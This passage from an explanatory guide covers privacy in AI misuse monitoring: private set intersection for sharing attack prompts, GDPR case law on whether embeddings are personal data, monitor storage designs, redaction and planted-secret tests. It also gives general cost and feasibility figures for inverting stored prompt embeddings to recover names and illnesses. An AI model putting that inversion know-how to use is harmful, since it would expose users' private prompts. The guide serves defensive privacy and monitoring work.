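3. They exchange the results, and each applies its secret power to the other's numbers. A's list becomes 40, 3 and 41, and B's becomes 3 and 43.
4. B returns A's list in its original order. A sees that its second number, 3, also appears on B's list, so Ben is on both.

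Ben's numbers match because the order of the powers makes no difference:

$$(7^3)^5 = (7^5)^3 = 7^{15} \equiv 3 \pmod{47}$$

A learns that B has banned Ben and that B's list has two entries. It doesn't learn about Dora. B learns only that A's list has three entries, unless A tells it about the match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent, so that neither company can work out the other's secret.

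Exchanging ordinary hashes would be simpler but much less secure, because A could hash millions of likely addresses and compare them with B's list. Private set intersection stops A from testing guesses without B's help, but A can still add guesses to its own list before the exchange, so B should limit the list's length and refuse frequent repeat exchanges.

The method also works on prompts that attackers copy word for word, such as a popular jailbreak. But changing one word gives a prompt a completely different hash, so it no longer matches. To find similar prompts, the companies would have to calculate the similarity of every pair of embeddings without revealing either one. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, comparing a thousand attacks with a million prompts takes about 1.5 trillion multiplications, which would be far slower on encrypted data.

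A shortcut is to give similar embeddings the same code. The companies agree on 16 random directions and record whether each embedding points towards or away from each one. Private set intersection can then compare the 16-digit codes. If two embeddings have an angle θ between them, their codes match with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{16}$$

At a similarity of 0.9, the chance of a match is only about 8%. Using 20 different codes raises the chance of at least one match to 83%, but unrelated embeddings then match about 0.03% of the time, which gives about 300,000 false matches among the billion pairs in this example. Longer codes would reduce false matches but miss more real ones.

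### Whether an embedding is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A provider that stores an embedding next to an account number can usually look up the account's owner, so the embedding is personal data for that provider even if no one can recover the prompt from it. It is less clear whether the embedding is personal data for a company that receives nothing else.

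The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on its decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each had a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could link the codes to people. Some of those people complained that the Board's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte.

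The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, so the remaining issue was whether anyone could identify the authors. The comments were pseudonymised, so linking them to people required extra information, which the Board kept separately. Because the Board had that information, the comments remained personal data for it. The Court said they might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation and the pseudonymisation actually prevented it from identifying the authors, including by comparing the comments with other data.

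A theoretical possibility of identifying someone does not make data personal. The Court disregards a method of identification if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. But if a recipient can reasonably identify people, the data are personal for the recipient and, for the purposes of the transfer, for the sender too.

The ruling concerns the data protection rules for EU institutions, but EU courts interpret those rules and the GDPR in the same way. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back for that court to decide a remaining issue.

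### A sender with accounts and a recipient with embeddings

Suppose a provider removes the account number attached to the embedding of "I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for my chemotherapy" and sends the embedding to a company that uses the same encoder. After spending a few hundred dollars on training, the recipient can often recover a short prompt in seconds, including the name. Because this does not take disproportionate effort, the embedding is probably personal data for both companies.

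The recipient could promise in the contract not to invert the embeddings. That promise is worth having, but the Court's example was of identification that the law forbids, and a court might not treat a contractual ban the same way.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a script that encrypts every file in a folder". Even if the recipient recovered this text perfectly from the embedding, it would not find a name. It would be in much the same position as Deloitte, which could read every comment in full. The ruling depends on whether the recipient can identify the author, not on whether it can read the text, so embeddings of prompts like this might be anonymous for that recipient.

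That argument is weaker if the recipient compares the embeddings with its own customers' prompts. Pham and colleagues used developers' conversations to show that similar prompts can reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. Companies that share embeddings to find a banned attacker want this result. A recipient can't easily claim that data are anonymous while using them to identify people. It has a better case if it uses them only to improve a detector and keeps them separate from its customer records. Even then, a file of thousands of embeddings will probably include some like Priya's. The recipient can't tell which without inverting them, so the safest course is to treat the whole file as personal data.

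The Court held that a sender must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it. This duty depends on whether the sender can identify those people, so a provider has to tell users in advance that it may share data about their prompts with other AI companies, even if those companies could never identify anyone.

The provider also needs a legal basis for sharing. One possible basis is "legitimate interests", which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses in relation to fraud prevention and information security. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), made final in November, set three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the company must need the data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. A company fails the second condition if a less intrusive method would reasonably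 work as well, so a provider would have to explain why synthetic examples or a written description wouldn't be enough. Sharing Priya's prompt faces a further obstacle, because the GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a specific exception applies.

### What regulators have added

The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the ruling, and they were still in progress in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. *Between nuance and caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) argues that the draft is compatible with the ruling. The draft lets a sender define the group of recipients against whom the pseudonyms must protect people. Under the draft, deleting the identifying information doesn't automatically make the remaining data anonymous. A provider that deletes its account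 records but keeps the embeddings therefore still has to show that nobody can reasonably identify the users.

Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for considering only the intended recipient, since a thief may be better at identifying people. She prefers the UK regulator's test of whether a motivated intruder could identify people. Under the UK guidance, a recipient that acts as the sender's contractor is also not assessed separately from the sender, so a provider couldn't treat embeddings as anonymous just because it had sent them to a database company working on its behalf. The Court did not decide this point.

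In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until October 30. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. This follows the Court's approach and leaves providers without a general rule on whether embeddings are personal data.

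The EDPB's comments on search data offer a closer parallel. The European Commission plans to specify how Google's parent, Alphabet, must share users' search queries and clicks with rival search engines. In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), points out that the required anonymisation protects only the person who searched. The GDPR still applies to data about anyone else in a query. Prompts raise the same problem, because people often write about relatives, patients or colleagues. If Priya named her husband in a prompt and described his illness, removing her account number would not protect him.

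### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have made it easier for a company to argue that data it can't link to anyone are not personal, even if another company could make the link. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

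The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation. An earlier working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed moving the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the GDPR's introductory text into a binding article. Parliament had not settled its position by October 22, and negotiations on a final text can't begin until it does. For now, a provider should plan on the existing definition and the Court's ruling.

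### The position in the United States

The US has no single equivalent of the GDPR, and the rules depend on the state and on who holds the data. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identifying data is legal rather than technical, because identifying data are regulated.

California's privacy law treats data as de-identified only if nobody can reasonably use them to infer information about a particular person or otherwise link them to that person. The company holding the data must also publicly promise not to re-identify them and bind recipients by contract. Since January 2025 the law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and AI systems that can output it. The law doesn't mention embeddings, but an embedding that a recipient can turn back into Priya's name and illness would probably count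 as personal information.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it would cover a hospital's own chatbot but not most consumer chatbots. The hospital could de-identify a prompt by removing 18 kinds of identifier, or by having an expert find that the risk of identification is very small. It can't pick a name out of an embedding's numbers, so to use the first method it would have to remove the identifiers before the encoder processed the text. Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its staff warned in 2024 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. A provider that called invertible embeddings "anonymous" in its privacy policy would also risk FTC action.

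## Choosing and testing a monitor design: a worked example

Thieves can't steal data that a provider never stored, and courts can't demand it, so the designer of a monitor mainly has to decide how little to keep. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, and 100 of them are serious misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network. The provider embeds prompts with text-embedding-3-small and deletes its records after 30 days.

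### Four designs for the same traffic

| Design | What it can detect | What a breach exposes | Can the provider re-examine past traffic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log every embedding | Known attacks, new kinds of attack, and activity spread over many prompts or accounts | 300 million embeddings, nearly all of harmless prompts | Yes, all of it |
| Log only flagged embeddings | Prompts that look suspicious on their own, and links among them | About 300,000 embeddings, over 99% of them of harmless prompts | Only the flagged part |
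| Log scores alone | Misuse the classifier already recognises, and accounts that keep scoring high | How suspicious each account looked, and when | No, but it can apply a lower threshold to old scores |
| Analyse across sessions in the customer's storage | Patterns within one customer's traffic | One customer's records, or only alerts if the thief copies the provider's files | Yes, through automated review, for whatever the customer still holds |

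If the provider logs every embedding, analysts can search the whole service for an attack that nobody recognised at the time, but the log will hold about 100,000 harmless records for every harmful one. A month of embeddings takes up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inverting them all would take one graphics card 38 years at the four seconds per prompt that Elaasar and Lopes needed, so a thief would probably pick out the most sensitive ones to invert first.

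The flagged store is about a thousand times smaller, so one card could invert all of it in two weeks. Each record would also be more damaging if leaked, because it shows that the provider suspected the user. For example, a leak could harm a pharmacist who had asked about lethal doses.

Scores reveal the least, and providers seem to treat them as less sensitive. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumer chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, but keeps the classifier scores for up to seven. A provider that has only scores can't rescore old prompts, but it can look for accounts whose prompts repeatedly scored just below the threshold.

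Customer-controlled storage, as in Private Safety Processing, splits the archive among customers. If 200 companies each sent an equal share of the traffic, a thief who broke into one company's storage would get at most 1.5 million prompts, though they would probably be in readable text. The design only works for customers that have their own storage, which excludes someone like Priya Nair, who uses a consumer app on her phone.

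### What flagged-only storage keeps

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, which sounds like a very good classifier.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Stored | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not stored | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |

The provider keeps about 10,090 records a day instead of 10 million. The share of them that are real misuse is

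$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny rate of false alarms fills the store with innocent people's records. Catching more misuse hardly changes this, since raising detection from 90% to 99% adds only nine records of harmful prompts. For half the records to come from harmful prompts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 111,000.

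The ten missed prompts leave no record, so analysts can't go back to them after learning what to look for. They probably include a disproportionate share of the misuse an analyst would most want to study, because a classifier is most likely to miss new techniques and requests that a skilled attacker has disguised.

If false alarms were random, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would have a 45% chance of at least one stored record within a month. In practice, false alarms will cluster among people whose work resembles misuse, such as network defenders and toxicologists. Those people could have dozens of records while most users have none.

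These numbers grow with the retention period. A provider that kept its flagged records for two years would eventually hold 7.4 million of them, of which about 66,000 would be correctly flagged.

A second check can remove many false alarms before the provider stores anything. Suppose a language model reads each flagged prompt while it is still in memory, rejects 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real misuse. The provider then stores about 585 records a day, of which 15% are real misuse, and misses 14 or 15 cases a day instead of 10.

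Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested a two-stage system of this kind at Microsoft. It detects chatbot behaviour that may harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have feelings. Simple classifiers screen each response using its embedding and pass likely cases to a language model. On responses that a person had labelled, 76% of flags were correct with the classifiers alone and 86% with both stages, and the full system still found about three-quarters of the cases. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first stage reduced the language model's workload by 97%.

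The 0.1% assumed here may be too low, judging by the flag rates on those ordinary conversations. Akpinar and colleagues report that the two stages together flagged 1.5% of responses and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The paper may have swapped these figures, because the combined system flags a response only if the language model agrees, so it should not flag more than the language model alone. At either rate, the invented service would produce at least 40,000 flags a day. Some would be correct, since chatbots claiming to have feelings are far more common than serious cyberattacks.

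### Monitoring responses instead of prompts

Akpinar and colleagues examine only what the chatbot writes, partly to limit the use of what people tell it. A misuse monitor could do the same. A harmful response shows that the model helped, and the provider could ignore requests that the model refused.

The approach would miss an attacker's failed attempts, including the hundreds of variations that may precede a successful one. It also protects privacy less than it seems to. The response to Priya Nair would be a sick note containing her name and illness, and an attacker can often work out much of a prompt from the response. A provider that stores embeddings of responses should protect them as carefully as embeddings of prompts.

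### Six decisions, in order

1. The provider names the detection task. "Catch misuse" is too vague to settle anything. Here the task is to catch people who ask for help breaking into networks, including those who spread the work over several days.
2. It finds the least data that serves the task. It can try scores alone on a set of planted attacks, and add flagged embeddings only if the scores miss too many. For this service, it might keep scores for every prompt and embeddings for flagged ones. It also has to count copies held elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring logs cover its embedding service as well, so the provider would need zero data retention there too.
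3. It removes personal details before embedding. The misuse classifier should still read the original prompt in memory, because a redaction tool might remove part of an attack.
4. It separates identifiers from embeddings. Each record carries a random code, and another database, with a different key and different staff, links codes to accounts. Changing the codes every week stops a thief from using them to follow one person for longer, but analysts then need the second database to follow a slow attack. Similar prompts still have similar embeddings, so the codes don't make the records anonymous.
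5. It sets deletion dates for the embeddings, any stored text, the table of codes and all backups. The embeddings should not outlast the text, because of the risk from matched pairs.
6. It restricts queries. An analyst might see only "match" or "no match" for up to 100 searches a day, with every search logged, because enough exact similarity scores would reveal the embedding itself.

The order of these decisions matters because each one limits the next. For example, a provider that starts by choosing an encryption system may end up protecting an archive it never needed.

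### Removing personal details before embedding

The provider has to redact prompts before encoding them, because it cannot remove a name from an embedding afterwards. Privacy Filter, a free redaction model that OpenAI released in April 2026, is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels each token as ordinary text or as part of a name, address, email address, phone number, web address, date, account number or secret such as a password. A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels as a whole, which prevents errors such as marking the middle of a phone number without the beginning. The provider replaces each marked detail with a placeholder.

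In Priya's prompt, the filter should replace her name and leave "chemotherapy", because illness is not one of its categories. Someone who inverted the embedding would learn that a user had cancer but not which user, unless the record could also be traced to her account.

On a large set of synthetic texts, Privacy Filter found 98% of personal details, and 94% of what it marked was correct. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) also reports harder tests, in which the percentage of details the filter found depended on whether the sentence explained what the detail was. The table gives these percentages.

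| Detail | No explanation | Explanation first, as in "my home number is …" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 96 | 100 |
| Name | 89 | 99 |
| Web address | 84 | 94 |
| Account number | 80 | 100 |
| Password or other secret | 36 | 71 |
| Phone number | 32 | 92 |
| Date | 22 | 89 |
| Street address or location | 21 | 41 |

The filter found 67% of details when the writer spelled out digits as words, and 63% when the text had unusual spaces. With an explanation first, it found 96% of details in English but only 72% to 82% in 11 other languages. The card also gives an overall figure of 86% for what appears to be the same English test, without explaining the difference. OpenAI says the filter does not guarantee anonymity and recommends testing it on the text it will process.

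Outside tests found larger gaps, though some of the worst scores need careful interpretation. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 collections of text. Its F1 was 0.86 on synthetic personal data and 0.46 on synthetic medical consultations. The medical score is low mainly because the filter removed too much. It found 82% of the labelled details, but only 32% of what it marked was labelled. That collection labels only details about the person asking, so some of the unlabelled text it removed was personal information about other people. Removing too much can make the monitor somewhat less accurate, but the 18% of labelled details that the filter missed would be included in the embeddings.

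Uppala also reports F1 scores of 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. Those tests used general text rather than private messages, and the filter scored 0.40 on the English version of the test. Many of the names presumably belonged to public figures, whom OpenAI trained the filter to ignore. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic messages, the filter found 86% of details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. A service with Ukrainian users should run its own test before relying on either set of results.

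Long texts give a filter more chances to fail. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools for hiding names and signs of race from prosecutors who decide on criminal charges. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. The paper promotes a rival tool, which did better, but the figure is plausible. If a case file mentions names 20 times and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each mention, about 64% of such files will still contain a name.

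People also disagree about what a filter should remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They agreed with the benchmark on 89% of the details it treats as always private, but on only 48% of those that depend on context. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1 on the full set of 200 documents, compared with an average of 0.71 for leading language models with tools. The provider therefore has to write its own rule for words like "chemotherapy", and may have to train the filter to follow it. Training on a tenth of a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions raised the filter's F1 on that collection from 0.55 to 0.96. Real prompts are more varied, so a provider should expect a smaller gain.

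Suppose 5% of the hypothetical service's prompts contain the user's name. At the miss rates in OpenAI's tests (0.6% to 11.5%), a log of every embedding would collect 3,000 to 57,500 names a day. If flagged prompts contain names just as often, a log of only their embeddings would collect about 3 to 58. Storing fewer prompts would therefore protect privacy more than improving the filter in this example, though the provider can do both.

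### A test with planted secrets

Published attack results come from other people's encoders, texts and settings. A provider can measure its own leakage before launch, without attacking real users' records, by planting invented people in its own system:

1. Testers write 3,000 realistic prompts, each with different wording, and put a randomly chosen invented name and eight-digit number in every one. Because the numbers are random, an attacker who guesses has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.
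2. They send the prompts through ordinary accounts, so that the same redaction, encoding and storage apply as for anyone else, and then copy the stored records.
3. A separate team attacks the records. It knows everything about the defence except the secrets and any keys that a thief would not have. It also gets whatever the worst plausible thief would have, such as the encoder and 10,000 other prompts with their stored records, and trains its attacks on records in exactly that form.
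4. The team submits ranked guesses, and the testers count how many secrets it recovered.
5. The testers also plant known attacks and harmless prompts, and measure how well the monitor tells them apart.

Storing only flagged prompts complicates the second step. If the 3,000 prompts were ordinary, the classifier would flag about three, and the team would have almost nothing to attack. So the testers have to either write suspicious-looking prompts or force the system to store the ordinary ones.

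The planted prompts should include the kinds that leak most. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) make the same case for a related problem, where an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular image. When they planted images chosen to resemble the most exposed ones and adapted the attack to each of five defences, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier tests had suggested. For embeddings, the most exposed prompts are probably short ones containing little besides a name and a fact, while rare names are the hardest for a redaction tool to catch.

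Scoring the secrets separately from the rest of the text also matters. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a collection of prompts with labelled personal details, lets researchers compare how often an attack recovers those details with how often it recovers the words around them. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* also measures the probability that the attack model gives to the sensitive words. A provider can treat a rise in that probability as a warning before the attack recovers anything.

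The provider then has to weigh the risk of exposing secrets against the ability to detect attacks. The results in this table are invented, and the last column shows how many of 1,000 planted attacks an analyst could find later by searching the stored embeddings.

| What the provider stores | Secrets recovered, of 3,000 | Attacks found, of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected embeddings | 1,900 | 900 |
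| Embeddings of redacted prompts | 140 | 890 |
| Redaction and moderate noise | 0 | 850 |
| Redaction and heavy noise | 0 | 310 |

The moderate noise level is the best choice here. Heavier noise might protect against a stronger attack, but it weakens the monitor so much that the provider would do better to store only scores.

The detection test needs many harmless prompts as well as attacks. If the classifier wrongly flags 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. At that rate, a test on only 1,000 prompts would usually find one false alarm or none. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using synthetic and public conversations for such tests, so that nobody has to read users' chats routinely. They also warn that a classifier's probabilities may not be accurate on live traffic. After launch, the provider can at least count daily flags without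 reading the flagged prompts.

### What zero recoveries means

Suppose the team recovers nothing in 3,000 trials. If its true success rate per trial is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The provider can therefore be 95% confident that this attack succeeds in at most about 0.1% of tries. A single recovery would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

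Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the design. If every stored record contained a secret, a rate of 0.1% would expose about ten secrets from each day of flagged records, but 10,000 from each day of a complete log. To put an upper limit of one in a million on the rate, the testers would need three million trials without a recovery. At four seconds per trial, that would take 139 days on one graphics card.

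The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real prompts. If 3,000 prompts are made by inserting different names into ten templates, they are closer to ten trials, because an attack that fails on one prompt may fail on all 300 from the same template. The limit does not apply to other attacks, including those that infer an illness without recovering a name.

### Signs of a faulty test

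The easiest fault to catch is an attack that doesn't work. The team should first run the attack on unprotected embeddings. If it recovers few secrets there, recovering none from the protected ones isn't evidence that the protection works. The result is also uninformative if the attack scores lower than a language model guessing without the embedding. *PANOPTICON* used a simplified attack to save computing time and rightly presents its recovery rates as a minimum.

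When a defence does surprisingly well in a test, it often means that the attackers didn't adapt to it, as in several published tests of noise and rounding. So the test report should state what the attackers knew, which stored records they trained on and how long they spent.

An average can hide a complete failure for a few people or prompts. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence that exposes one person completely and protects everyone else. Adding more protected people can make its average score look arbitrarily good. If 30 of the 3,000 planted prompts contained only a password and the team recovered all 30 but no others, the overall recovery rate would be only 1%. The provider should therefore report results separately for short prompts, rare names and each language.

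Aerni and colleagues also object to comparing a new defence with a badly tuned version of an old one. A provider that has built an elaborate transformation should check whether plain noise, tuned to the same detection rate, protects the secrets equally well.

A high detection score is suspect if the developers had already used the test examples to improve the system. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* reports this problem in its own test of the rival tool, so the tool's leakage may look lower than it is. A test on a laboratory copy without backups, crash reports or retries is also suspect, because any of these could hold the original text in the real system.

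### When to repeat the test

The provider should repeat all the tests when it adopts a new encoder or redaction model, because the old results don't apply to the new model. It should do the same after any change that could help a thief, such as longer retention, an extra field in each record, a new company with access, or a leak of matched pairs. It should also test again when it adds a language or a new type of customer, since both the filter and the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar text.

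The provider should also keep the planted records after the first test and run each important new attack on them. This takes little effort and involves no real person's data. The provider should check for new attacks on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, in case nobody is following the research.

The provider should decide before launch how it will respond to a bad test result. If a new attack recovers the planted secrets, the safest response is to delete the stored embeddings at once and go back to storing only scores until a better defence passes the test.
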